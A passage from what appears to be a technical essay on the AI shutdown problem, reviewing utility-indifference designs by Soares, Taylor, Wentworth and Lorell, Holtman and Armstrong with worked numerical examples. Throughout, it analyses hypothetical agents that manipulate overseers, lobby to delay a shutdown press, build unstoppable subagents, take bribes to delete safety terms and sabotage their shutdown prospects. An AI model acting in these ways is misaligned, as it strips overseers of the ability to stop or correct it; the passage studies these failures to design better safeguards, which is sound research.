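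In general, the agent will give up as much as w / (1 − w) points of U_N for each point of U_S that it protects. The stop routine protects 1,000 points on the original scale and 1 point on the reduced one, which gives these limits:

| Weight on the press case, w | Most the agent will pay for the stop routine, original U_S | Most it will pay, U_S divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
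| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 9 |

The weight and the scale are thus a single adjustable number. So8res also observed in the thread that a designer who wants odds of 2 to 1 in favour of U_S could just as well double U_S. The theory doesn't determine what the number should be. In the simple switch, a badly chosen scale gave the agent a motive to cause or prevent a press. Causal indifference removes that motive, but the scale still determines how much utility the agent will give up to be stoppable, from a ten-thousandth of a point to more than the value of the whole project.

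Carey and Everitt's proof solves the problem by making k as large as necessary. If expected normal utility lies between −100 and 100 and a helper would fail to stop only once in a million presses, its argument requires a k above 200 million. An agent with that k would abandon a building worth 100 points to remove a risk that most builders would accept.

No single setting suits every helper, either. In the thread, lackofcheese imagined an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it, builds an army of subagents, and judges that making them corrigible isn't worth the added risk of failure. Suppose that U_S deducts 1,000 points for any unstoppable helper and w is 0.01, so that the agent will give up at most 10.1 points to add a stop function. If adding one to the army means giving up 50 points, the agent leaves it out. Making U_S ten times larger raises the limit to 101, so the agent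 includes the stop function, but it will then also give up as many as 101 points to make a garden sprinkler stoppable. To fix this, lackofcheese proposed a U_S that deducts more for larger failures, say 1 point for the sprinkler and 100,000 for the army. So8res agreed with the concern and said that specifying U_S is "really hard".

One obvious candidate for w is the true chance of a press. According to the Arbital article, Taylor and Chris Olah considered a rule like this. The agent looks for a stable action, meaning one that is best when w equals the chance of a press that the action leads to. Such an action may not exist. Suppose the programmers will press the button with probability 0.1 if they see unstoppable software and 0.0001 if they see stoppable software. With w at 0.1, the stoppable software scores 89.1 and the unstoppable software −10, so the agent prefers the stoppable software.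 But writing it lowers the chance of a press to 0.0001, and with w at 0.0001 the unstoppable software is better, at 99.89 to 98.99. Writing that raises the chance back to 0.1, so neither action is stable. Even when a stable action exists, the rule sets only the weight, and the designer still has to choose the scale.

### Bad bets

Armstrong soon found a flaw in So8res's formula. Suppose people have pressed the button, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 point of U_N now and gets 2 points back if the button was not pressed. U_N is otherwise 0, and the deal does not affect U_S. The agent should refuse, since it would lose the point and get nothing back.

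The agent's answer depends on what "no press" means in the deal. So8res separated the button's official state from everything else the agent observes, including people pressing the button, and applied the do-operator only to the official state. If the deal pays out when people don't press, the agent imagines that the official state is "unpressed" while people still press the button, so it expects to lose 1 point and refuses. If the deal pays out when the official state is "unpressed", the agent expects −1 + 2 = 1 and accepts. So8res conceded that the agent was "blackmailable". He thought the natural fix was to stop the agent from believing that anyone else could act on the official state, but he expected this to be very difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

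Taylor generalised the objection two years later. A causally indifferent agent cares only about the two rare cases in which the hidden mechanism controls the button. In those cases the state of the button is unrelated to what people want or how hard they push, so the agent acts as if these were always unrelated, and anyone with more ordinary beliefs can make money from the agent.

Suppose people are as likely as not to try to press the button, and w is 0.5. A bookmaker offers the agent 3 points if the button ends up in a different state from the one people tried to put it in, and takes 1 point if the states match. The agent wrongly treats the button's state as independent of what people tried to do, so it calculates an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts. The button works, so the states match and the agent loses 1 point. It will lose another each time the bookmaker repeats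 the offer. Setting w to the true chance of a press doesn't help, because the two are already equal here.

### When the button fails to depress

Taylor's other problem, which she credits Yudkowsky with noticing, is more dangerous. If people tried to press the button and it didn't go down, they would try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs, and this would leave it with less U_N.

In reality the button works, so people hardly ever need the bombs. But the U_N part of the agent's score comes entirely from cases in which the mechanism has jammed the button. In some of those cases, people have pressed it, seen it fail and resorted to the bombs. The agent therefore prefers a policy that keeps people from interfering after a failed press, and it could do this through psychological manipulation.

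Suppose people will try to press with probability 0.5, the project is worth 100 if they leave it alone and 20 if they bomb it, and manipulating them in advance reduces that value by 5. Given do(no press), the agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 without manipulation and 95 with it. If the manipulation makes no difference under U_S, the agent goes ahead for any w below 1, manipulating real people to guard against a danger that exists almost only in its planning.

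The older design does not have this incentive. If the button works, conditioning on no press means conditioning on people who didn't want to press it, and they have no use for bombs. The do-operator prevents the behaviour with the coin by separating the button from its causes, but this also creates a world in which people want the agent off and the button is unpressed.

The problem extends to the construction machinery. A causally indifferent agent with a suitable weight will write software that halts the diggers when the button is pressed. If the button seemed to fail, the overseers might cut off the diggers' fuel. If a lock on the fuel supply would lower U_N by 1 point but prevent a loss of 40 points in the case that the agent plans for, the agent will fit the lock. The machinery will then stop when the button is pressed but be protected against every other attempt to stop it.

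Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails but rejected this as brittle and unrealistic. She attributed both problems to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. She thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that doesn't use causal counterfactuals, but she was quite unsure whether one exists.

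### Two evaluators with vetoes

John Wentworth and David Lorell returned to the problem in 2024 with *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which splits the agent into two parts and gives each a veto. They call the parts subagents, but "evaluators" is less confusing because the parts are components of a single agent, not helpers that it builds. The normal evaluator maximises U_N given do(no press), and the shutdown evaluator maximises U_S given do(press). The agent takes an action only if both agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

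Vetoes alone would not keep such an agent away from the button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that has no preference between two groups of outcomes but has preferences within each group. Suppose the groups are running and shutdown, a press is 50% likely, and half of all projects turn out well. The agent can arrange for the button to be pressed exactly when a project turns out badly. The total chance of a press remains 50%, so the agent has made no trade between running and shutdown, but every project that runs is now a good one. This is called trammelling, and it is another form of the coin example.

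A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post thought that their two evaluators would do the same. In his example, three situations are equally likely: the button is pressed, it is unpressed, or the AI gains control of it. The third is worth 6 to the normal evaluator and −6 to the shutdown evaluator, and the others are worth 0 to both. If the agent presses the button whenever it gains control, the normal evaluator's average given no press is 0, and the shutdown evaluator's average given a press is −3. If the agent leaves the button alone, those averages are 3 and 0, so both evaluators prefer that. Wentworth replied that this calculation uses ordinary conditioning. With the do-operator, neither evaluator treats the agent as able to affect the button, and the commenter accepted the point.

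Wentworth and Lorell make three claims for the design:

- **The agent responds to the button.** Each evaluator is sure that the button will be in its own favoured state, so each gladly agrees that the one that turns out to be right will control the second action.
- **It keeps its options open.** Any first action must be at least as good as the default under both U_N and U_S.
- **It does not manipulate the button.** This is the claim they are least confident of, because bets with outside agents might create an incentive to interfere.

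The proposal is meant to make the agent build child agents that respond to the button without manipulating it, and whose own children do the same. The shutdown evaluator's veto is supposed to ensure this. A child that simply maximised U_N would presumably do worse than the default under U_S, so the evaluator would veto it. The proposal does allow the agent to create such a child if this does no worse than the default.

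Suppose the default in the construction example is to do nothing, which is worth 0 under both functions. The shutdown evaluator rejects the unstoppable software, which is worth −1,000 under U_S, and can accept the stoppable software, which is worth 0. Dividing U_S by 1,000 makes no difference because −1 is still below 0, so a veto solves the problem of scale, within its limits.

The protection depends instead on the default. Suppose that old machines are already running on the site and that doing nothing would leave them running after a press, which is worth −2,000 under U_S. Both kinds of software now beat the default under both functions, so the evaluators have to bargain. Wentworth and Lorell leave the method of bargaining open and would give most of the power to the normal evaluator. One standard method, due to the mathematician John Nash, raises each side's gain over the default to an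 exponent equal to its share of the bargaining power, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product. The normal evaluator gains 100 from the unstoppable software and 99 from the stoppable software, while the other evaluator gains 1,000 and 2,000. The agent therefore writes the stoppable kind unless the normal evaluator has more than about 98.6% of the power. The share of power now affects the choice as w did before. Wentworth makes much the same point in the comments, where he says that the probability the whole agent seems to give to a press mostly reflects the evaluators' bargaining power.

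If doing nothing scores well enough under U_S, the shutdown evaluator will veto everything else and the agent will do nothing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore require U_S to rank some available action above doing nothing. One commenter described an investment that loses 1 point at first and earns 10 at every later step, and expected the shutdown evaluator to veto it because that evaluator is certain the button will be pressed early. Wentworth answered that this depends on U_S, which need not count those points.

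Other commenters worried that either evaluator might threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share, or try to destroy the other before the button was pressed. Wentworth and Lorell had already listed evaluators breaking out of the arrangement as a problem they were not solving. A simpler suggestion was to drop the evaluators and have one agent choose among actions that beat the default under both functions. That removes the bargaining, but if the agent chose the action that scored highest under U_N, it would write the unstoppable software on the site with the old machines, because −1,000 is better than −2,000 and 100 is better than 99.

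Taylor's problems also carry over. The first comment on the post warned that the agent would bet heavily that the button is independent of the human pressing it. Wentworth's first idea was to add a third evaluator with ordinary beliefs, whose only goal would be to win bets inside the agent, which would correct the agent's odds. He had no argument either way on whether this evaluator would start to influence the button. The bomb problem also returns, because the normal evaluator plans for an unpressed button even when people have tried to press it. The shutdown evaluator has no reason to veto the manipulation unless it makes a shutdown go worse.

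### Which parts of the system does the agent maintain?

An agent that plans with the do-operator looks after everything downstream of the button but neglects whatever could affect the button itself. Wentworth confirmed, when asked, that the shutdown evaluator would not veto the button's removal, because it is certain of a press either way. The post acknowledges that the agent makes no effort to keep the button working, or even to keep its human operators alive. Soares and colleagues had asked that a corrigible agent at least report broken safety measures.

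Where the designer applies the operator matters for helpers. One commenter supposed that the evaluators take for granted the signal that reaches the agent, not the state of the button itself. When they agree to copy the agent, they will leave out the equipment that carries the signal, since each is convinced that the right signal will arrive anyway, and the button will have no effect on the copies. Wentworth replied that both evaluators want an accurate reading of the button, because each expects the button to favour it.

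The reply works for the shutdown evaluator if the operator acts on the button. That evaluator expects a press, and a copy with no receiver would miss it. The normal evaluator has less reason to want a receiver, since a copy without one behaves as though nobody had pressed. So whether the copy gets a receiver depends on the shutdown evaluator's veto or bargaining power. If the operator acts on the signal instead, neither evaluator assigns any value to the receiver, and the commenter is right. The same choice between button and signal arises for every helper with its own link to the overseers.

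A further difficulty arises if the button can be pressed in later rounds. Another commenter imagined the evaluators agreeing to build a successor that will serve U_N forever if the button is not pressed in the first round, and U_S forever if it is. Both evaluators like the deal because each is sure the first round will end in its favor. If nobody presses the button in that round, the successor ignores every later press and eventually destroys the button. Someone pointed out in reply that the basic model allows only one chance to press the button.

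For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell propose one evaluator for each time the first press might come, and another for the case where no press comes. The evaluator for a fifth-day press could then veto a successor that responds to the button only on the first day. But if doing nothing, the default, would also leave machines running on the fifth day, that evaluator may have to accept a successor that does no worse.

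## Can a penalty for losing the ability to shut down repair the design?

A simpler repair than fixed weights or vetoes is to keep the correction term and subtract points whenever the agent makes itself or its helpers harder to stop. Soares and colleagues considered penalties before they wrote down any formula, including one for building new agents without shutdown buttons. They rejected the approach because an agent that still has a reason to misbehave will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They objected even to penalties that seem to have no gaps, because they thought it was a mistake for programmers to run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, however sure they were that it would fail.

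This objection is stronger against penalties for manipulation than against penalties for unstoppable helpers. An agent that wants to stay on may stand to lose the whole value of running, so it will search hard for a loophole. An indifferent agent doesn't care whether its machines keep running after the shutdown button is pressed. It leaves out the stop routine because including it would lower its score by a point, so it can gain at most that point by evading the penalty. It would still use a loophole that lowered its score by less than a point.

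### A correction for the car factory

Holtman develops such a penalty in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, revised 2020) and tests it in simulation. The simulated agent runs a car factory. It receives a reward at each time step and maximises the sum of its future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Before a button press, the agent earns 2 points for each petrol car it makes and 1 for each electric car. After a press, it loses 2 points for each petrol car and still earns 1 for each electric car. These rules stand in for U_N and U_S, although a press here ends only petrol-car production, not the agent's operation.

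In each step, the agent can build 10 cars of either type, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying to hasten or delay the button press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after step 6. The simulated agent knows all this in advance, and without a correction it lobbies for delay. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after a press to exactly 2 points, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5 points the agent lobbied for an earlier press, so this correction has the same balancing problem as the simple switch.

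Holtman's correction uses two quantities, defined for any state x of the world:

V_N(x) = the total normal reward that a U_N-maximiser could expect from x onwards

V_S(x) = the total shutdown reward that a U_S-maximiser could expect from x onwards

At the moment of the press, the agent receives

f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Like f in the 2015 design, f_c compensates the agent for its lost normal future and subtracts what it can expect from shutdown. But f averages over cases in which nobody presses the button, and that average is undefined when the agent is certain that a press is coming, as it often is in the factory. When Holtman simulated a version of the 2015 formula with zero in place of the undefined term, the agent lobbied. f_c doesn't need this average because it starts from the actual state at the press. With f_c, the agent didn't lobby at any of the strengths he tested in this world.

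f_c also changes what the agent does about the coin and the arm. Holtman offered it a gamble that produces 20 cars or none, with a free arm that presses the button after a loss. Under the 2015 formula, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. With f_c it never gambled at worse than even odds, because it considered the odds alone and ignored the arm.

### Why the correction does not cancel the penalty

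The agent with f_c still neglects whatever it will need after a press. In one run, a process in the factory would disable the agent's electric-car equipment at step 10. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by giving up one car, but it did not. It built petrol cars until the press, then electric cars until the equipment failed, and then stood idle.

Holtman's remedy is a second term, g_c, which he adds to the normal reward at every step:

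g_c(x) = −10,000 if V_S(x) is below 5, and 0 otherwise

The agent now receives a large penalty in any state from which it could not do at least modestly well after a button press. With g_c, it gave up the car and saved the equipment.

Making U_S harsher had no effect in the construction project, because the correction f rose to match. The penalty g_c avoids this because it is part of the normal utility, which the correction adds instead of subtracting. Suppose the construction agent loses 10,000 points of U_N whenever its best attainable shutdown utility is below −500. The unstoppable software, which scores −1,000 under U_S, then falls from 100 to −9,900 under U_N. Its correction becomes −9,900 − (−1,000) = −8,900, so the total after a press is −1,000 − 8,900 = −9,900. The stoppable software still scores 99 with or without a press, so the agent writes it. The penalty is the same whether or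 not anyone presses the button, so it gives the agent no reason to hasten or delay a press.

The argument about best first actions still holds, but for U_N plus g_c. An agent that gives up a car to protect equipment it will use only after a button press isn't maximising U_N alone. Holtman treats this as a permitted exception to Desideratum 5, which amounts to choosing the weaker reading of "otherwise". He adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for shutdown to be minimally successful.

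Unlike a penalty that the programmers write directly into U_N, g_c is based on U_S, so it penalizes the agent for runaway machinery even if U_N does not. However, g_c protects only against outcomes that U_S accounts for, and Holtman's own U_S does not account for a plant that makes only petrol engines.

### Two assembly lines

To test the design on subagents, Holtman let the agent build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars and is run by a subagent. One version of the subagent stops production when the parent agent signals it to, and the other cannot process the signal. Both versions cost the same to build.

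| Agent | Second line | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Delays the press |
| f_c alone | Indifferent between the two | None |
| f_c with g_c | Stoppable | None |
| 90% of f_c, without g_c | Stoppable | Delays the press slightly |

To simplify the sums, we assume that the factory runs forever and that a steady 10 points per step is worth 100 in total. After a press, an agent with an unstoppable second line earns 10 points per step from electric cars and loses 20 from the petrol cars it can't prevent, so V_S is −100, far below the threshold of 5. If the second line is stoppable, the signal takes one step to arrive, so the agent gets −10 in the first step and 10 in each later one. V_S is 80, and no penalty applies.

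Even with g_c, the parent waits until the press to send the stop signal, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars, which lowers the score under U_S by 20 points. The uncorrected agent avoids this by sending the signal one step earlier. The penalty gives the corrected agent a reason to be able to stop its helper, but no reason to stop it in time for an expected press.

Because the two lines cost the same, the simulation shows only that g_c breaks a tie. But the formula implies that a penalty of 10,000 points in every step would also outweigh any plausible saving from the unstoppable line, just as it outweighed the car that the agent gave up to save its equipment.

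The threshold is the weak point because V_S measures the prospects of the whole factory. Success in one place can keep V_S high enough to avoid the penalty even when nobody can stop one of the helpers. Suppose the main line could make 30 electric cars per step after a press instead of 10. With the unstoppable petrol line running, the factory would still earn 10 points per step, which makes V_S equal to 100. No penalty would apply, and the agent would choose the unstoppable line for even the smallest saving. It could even add electric capacity just to stay above the threshold. Soares and colleagues expected an agent to find this sort of gap.

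Raising the threshold to 200 would close this gap, because V_S would be 280 with a stoppable line. But suppose a fire then left the factory able to make only 10 electric cars per step. V_S could no longer exceed 100 whichever second line the agent built, so the agent would lose 10,000 points per step in every case, and the penalty would no longer affect which line it chose. A penalty that grew with the size of the shortfall would avoid this, but the designer would then have to choose the rate at which the agent trades normal utility for shutdown utility.

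### Correcting only part of the difference

The last agent in the table has no g_c. It receives only 90% of f_c, so after a press its total is 0.9 × V_N + 0.1 × V_S, and it is not compensated for a tenth of any damage to its shutdown prospects. Holtman describes this as letting some awareness of what follows a press "leak into" the agent's earlier decisions. This also gives the agent a weak motive to delay the press, and it spent two steps lobbying.

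In the construction project, a 90% correction leaves the unstoppable software with 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10 after a press and the stoppable software with 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0 = 89.1. If the chance of a press is 0.5, their expected scores are 45 and 94.05, so the agent writes the stop routine. But having written it, the agent gets 99 without a press and 89.1 with one, and would give up nearly 5 points of its expected score to be certain of avoiding a press. A larger correction reduces that motive and also makes the agent less willing to protect itself:

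| Share of the correction | Loss from a press, with stoppable software | Chance of a press above which the agent writes the stop routine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

Partial correction lies between the simple switch and full indifference. Unlike causal indifference, it leaves the stop routine dependent on the real chance of a press, which the agent has a reason to reduce. g_c avoids this problem because it applies however unlikely a press is.

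### Does the agent protect its own shutdown behaviour?

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* attributes part of the 2015 failure to the way Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. Their agent's utility function lies outside the world, where no event can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anything else that reaches its computer can rewrite it. The agent judges each possible successor by its own current reward function.

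In the simulation, the agent with f_c could change the reward for making a petrol car after a button press from −2 to another number. It was indifferent to a change to 0.5, since electric cars would still earn more and its behaviour would stay the same. It refused a change to 1 or more. So f_c alone makes the agent protect its shutdown behaviour from rewriting, but doesn't make it prefer a stoppable assembly line.

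The reason lies in what f_c subtracts. V_S(x) is what a faithful U_S-maximiser could get from the state x, even if the agent actually present in x has stopped being one. If the agent rewrites its reward function so that it will go on making petrol cars, it does badly after the press while V_S(x) stays the same, so nothing compensates it. An unstoppable line changes x itself. Even a faithful agent would do badly there, so V_S(x) falls and f_c rises. In a factory that runs forever, the figures at the moment of the press are:

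| Before the press, the agent has | V_N | V_S | Shutdown reward it actually gets | f_c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Rewritten itself to keep making petrol cars | 200 | 100 | −200 | 100 | −100 |
| Built a stoppable second line | 400 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Built an unstoppable second line | 400 | −100 | −100 | 500 | 400 |

Holtman is therefore right about self-modification. Moving the reward function into the world lets his model separate damage to the agent from damage to its surroundings, and f_c compensates only for the latter. But his explanation doesn't extend to helpers. The last two rows tie even though the reward function is inside the world, which is why he needs g_c.

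The protection also depends on how likely a press is. In the table, an agent that rewrites itself loses 300 points if the press comes, so at a 1% chance of a press the expected loss is about 3 points. g_c adds nothing here, because it too depends on what a faithful agent could achieve.

Subtracting the prospects of a hypothetical agent creates another loophole, which Holtman found while trying to complete his proof. The real agent's computer holds the full reward function, while the hypothetical agent's holds only U_S. The real agent can build a device that checks which function is present and sabotages electric-car production if it finds U_S alone. This lowers V_S, though the device never acts against the real agent. If the device would stop production entirely, V_S falls from 100 to 0, f_c rises from 100 to 200, and the agent's total after a press rises from 200 to 300. In the simulation,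 the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner.

Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. He first considers shielding the computer and surrounding it with noise generators, so that no device could read the reward function. He prefers to change the correction so that the hypothetical agent has the same full reward function as the real one but acts only on U_S, in which case no device could tell the two agents apart.

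### The bribe

To measure how strongly the agent protects its reward function, Holtman introduced a creature called the Bribal Cat. Just before step 3, the cat offers the agent new petrol cars if it will delete f_c, the correction in its reward function. The agent refused when offered 4 cars and accepted when offered 6. Its successor, which had no correction, then lobbied to delay the button press.

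The agent would give up all of its indifference for only 12 points, the value of six petrol cars. It judges its successor by its current reward function, which marks the successor down mainly for the car it fails to build in each step it spends lobbying. That function includes no penalty for the delay itself. The number of points needed therefore depends on how much production the agent would lose, and doesn't reflect what people lose when they can't stop petrol-car production on time.

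At some levels of lobbying power, the agent began to lobby before it had accepted the deal. It foresaw the deal and tried to put its successor in a position where the successor's actions would score well under the original function. So an agent that expects to lose its correction term may start interfering with the button while the term is still in place.

Holtman then subtracted 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent now refused 5,004 cars in exchange for a change and accepted 5,006. Because each car is worth 2 points, the penalty had raised the number of cars needed by exactly 5,000. He warns against making the penalty much larger, because an agent with a great deal to lose would build elaborate defences against remote dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to extort. An attacker could demand two cars for leaving the reward function alone, and the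 agent would hand them over even if the threat were hardly credible. The same reasoning applies to g_c, since someone could threaten to wreck the equipment that the agent needs after a press.

### What the proof covers

Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N plus g_c before a press and exactly like a U_S-maximiser after one. The main condition is that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. The others are that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent's computer contains. With the improved correction that prevents virtual self-sabotage, only the main condition is necessary. The proof also covers agents that are still learning about the world, if their predictions are consistent enough.

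The Cat's offer violates the main condition because it makes taking the bribe better than any action that preserves the reward function. Holtman accepts that no agent can be corrigible in every world. His other example is a world where an Unstoppable Weasel chews through the wiring of the agent's computer whatever the agent does.

For Desiderata 2 and 3, Holtman relies on engineering. In his simulations, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if doing so raised production by 1%. The designer therefore has to make sure that tampering always reduces production. Holtman suggests that the agent's computer require a regular message, signed with a secret key, that permits it to keep using U_N. People press the button by stopping the messages, and the agent can't disable it without breaking the encryption or stealing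 the key.

The proof doesn't establish Desideratum 4. For successors, Holtman points to the agent's incentive to preserve its reward function, which he separately proves extends to U_S whenever a press is possible. For helpers that do the agent's main job, he points to the simulation with the two assembly lines. For helpers that do only part of the job, he assumes that the agent's ordinary interest in controlling its equipment will be enough. The theorem about behaviour before a press implies only that helpers will be stoppable if the best plan under U_N plus g_c makes them so, and it doesn't establish when that is the case.

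### What the later paper concedes

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the design from a stop button to a terminal through which people can upload new reward functions. He lists subagents without a stop button among the remaining concerns about such systems, and writes that proving anything about the creation and control of subagents is "still largely open". He still expects that penalties for lost flexibility will lead an agent to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and events uncertain.

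The paper also generalises g_c, which checks only one set of prospects. The designer chooses many reward functions, covering a wide range of products or activities, and subtracts points when the agent becomes less able to score well on any one of them. This could catch helpers that U_S misses. If one of the functions rewarded an empty building site, the agent would lose points for diggers that nobody could recall. The penalties are part of the reward function that people upload, so people can adjust the penalties later.

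Like Soares and colleagues, Holtman rejects penalties as the main defence against manipulation. He argues that an agent with an enormous amount to gain would be strongly motivated to find their loopholes, so he uses the correction term instead. He keeps penalties for narrower purposes, such as guarding the agent's computer. In his example, sensors watch an empty zone 5 metres wide around the computer, and the agent loses points if anything enters.

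In his procedure for setting this penalty, the designer caps the reward for making cars at twice the expected rate of production, then makes the penalty just large enough to outweigh the most the agent could gain by tampering. A far larger penalty would lead a capable agent to divert all its resources from making cars to protecting the computer, and might endanger people who never meant to attack it.

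A penalty of the right size can still fail if the agent doesn't expect it to apply. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it to tamper with the computer. The agent has never seen how the sensors respond to such a robot, and wrongly estimates that they have a 0.027% chance per step of detecting it. g_c has the same weakness, because a parent that wrongly believes its diggers will halt on command expects no penalty and doesn't fix them.

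In case the agent finds a way past the sensors, Holtman proposes a decoy. The designer puts the same kind of sensors around a simple button inside the factory, offers a high reward for pressing it undetected, and connects it to the agent's shutdown procedure. An agent that learned to defeat the sensors would press this button first and shut itself down. The decoy is meant to make the agent's first success harmless, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never searches for a way around its safeguards.

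The paper also describes a world in which the corrected agent still lobbies. If the agent kept making petrol cars after the update that should stop it, people would attack the factory within three steps and disable the petrol-car equipment. The attack never happens because the agent always obeys the update. But f_c gives the agent the utility it would have received by continuing, and that hypothetical future includes the attack. At intermediate levels of lobbying power, the agent therefore lobbies to delay the update. Taylor's causally indifferent agent manipulates people for much the same reason, to prevent the bombing it plans for. Holtman's agent lobbies even though it meets all six of his desiderata, as he acknowledges in the revised version of the 2019 paper.

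Holtman gives two reasons why results about subagents are hard to obtain. A model that includes them soon has many agents acting in the same world, which makes it very complex. Game theory also shows that creating an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. For example, a factory that could not call off its price war might scare a rival out of the market. If the agent gained more from winning than it lost from the penalty, it would build the subagent and accept the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this in every contest would have to be close to the arbitrarily large one he warns against.

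## Can indifference be extended to the agents that the agent creates?

Holtman's penalty treats a helper as part of the parent's surroundings, like any other machine that may or may not halt. A designer could instead treat the helper as an agent with its own button, and try to make the parent indifferent to that button too. Such an extension might secure up to three things:

- Non-interference: the parent does not try to change the chance that people press a helper's button.
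- Provision: the parent makes only helpers that have a working button.
- Inheritance: those helpers also make only helpers with working buttons, and so on down the line.

A parent agent can leave the shutdown button on one digger intact and still build the next digger without one. It can also put shutdown buttons on ten site-management programs, each of which then writes software for its own machines that can't be shut down. An agent under the simple switch may give its subagents a shutdown routine but work hard to keep people from using it.

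### Indifference to another agent's button

Ordinary utility indifference does not guarantee even non-interference, because f compensates the parent only when people press the parent's own button. Suppose the construction project is worth 100 points if a digger keeps running and 70 if people press a button that halts only the digger. If the chance of a press is 0.5, the parent expects 85 points and would give up almost 15 to keep anyone from reaching the digger's button.

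In *Indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) illustrates the gap with two self-driving cars training on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controller brakes it remotely. There will be no ice at the race, so the controller compensates the car for the braking to keep it from learning to avoid ice. The car then has no reason to avoid icy patches. Its rival discovers that it can win by forcing the other car onto one, and eventually both cars use this tactic.

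A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning if the race runs normally, and is certain to win if it forces Car 1 onto the ice:

| Situation | Car 1 expects | Car 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Normal race | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Car 1 braked, no compensation | 0 | 1 |
| Car 1 braked, compensation for Car 1 only | 0.6 | 1 |
| Car 1 braked, compensation for both | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With Henrik Åslund, Armstrong worked out a general correction that produces the last row. Their model has a fixed set of n agents. On each turn, all of them see the same observation and each takes an action, which the others also see. A set of switches determines which reward function each agent should have. The notation is:

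b_t = the setting of all the switches on turn t

r(b_t)_i = the reward function that this setting gives to agent i

π\*(r(b_t)) = the agents' policies, each optimal for its own reward function under this setting

Armstrong and Åslund leave open what "optimal" means when several agents respond to one another. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

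On each turn, agent i receives its ordinary reward under the previous turn's setting, plus a correction. Without discounting, the correction after a history h_t is

C_i(h_t) = E[r(b_{t−1})_i | h_t, π\*(r(b_{t−1}))] − E[r(b_t)_i | h_t, π\*(r(b_t))]

The correction adds what agent i would have expected if nobody's switch had changed and subtracts what it expects under the new setting. If no switch changes, the two amounts are equal and the correction is zero. If any switch changes, even another agent's, the correction replaces agent i's new expectation with its old one. In the race, Car 1's correction is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and Car 2's is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

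The proof works backwards from the last turn, when there is no future to correct and each agent acts on the current reward function. One turn earlier, the correction makes the future worth what it would have been without a further change, so the agents again act on the current functions. The same argument applies to every earlier turn, so the agents always behave as though the current reward functions will last forever.

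In the construction project, this correction gives the parent 100 − 70 = 30 points when people halt the digger. The parent then expects 100 points whether or not they halt it, so it will not use any resources to guard the digger's button, a property called non-interference.

In a comment on the post, David Manheim described the cars' tactic as an example of a wider class of problems in which agents exploit each other's incentives. Armstrong replied that standard indifference had worked as intended by making each agent indifferent to its own interruption, but that "mutual indifference has to be specifically designed for."

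### Helpers that are not on the list

In the formalism, all n agents take their reward functions from the switches, so it assumes that each agent has a working button but does not ensure it. The formula includes an agent created after the designer sets the terms only if the designer foresaw that agent.

Suppose the parent later buys a crane, and the project loses 20 points if people halt the crane. The crane is not one of the n agents and its button is not one of the switches, so when people press that button, the correction is zero and the parent loses the 20 points. The parent will therefore guard the crane's button while leaving the digger's alone. Manheim raised this possibility in the same discussion, pointing out that a designer has to know a good deal about every agent to calculate the correction, so agents that join later could break the indifference. He also doubted that the calculation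 would converge, because the agents' best policies may depend on the rewards the designer is trying to calculate.

Reserving places on the list for helpers that the parent might build would give the parent no reason to make those helpers stoppable. The parent acts as though the present setting will last forever, so it leaves out the stop routine, as in Theorem 6. C_i cancels the resulting loss, just as f does.

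There is an exception when the agents cannot see all the buttons. Armstrong and Åslund then have each agent maximise an average of the reward functions it might currently have, weighted by their probabilities. If the parent thought there was a 20% chance that people had already pressed its button, it would score the unstoppable software at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −120 and the stoppable software at 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 0 = 79.2, so it would write the stop routine. Only doubt about the button's present state has this effect. A parent that can see that its button is unpressed leaves the routine out, even if it is certain that people will press the button tomorrow.

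### A helper that outlives its parent

An agent may also use a new helper to get around the terms of its own indifference. This possibility came up in the discussion of *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*, a LessWrong post that proposes a variation on Armstrong's random event.

The programmers draw a random number x between 0 and 10^100. They put it through a function f (unrelated to the correction term) that is slow to reverse, keep the result y = f(x), and erase x. Both the off-switch and the agent's code contain y. When somebody presses the switch, a powerful computer takes about 0.1 seconds to recover x from y. The switch then terminates the agent unless x is 0, so it works in all but about one case in 10^100.

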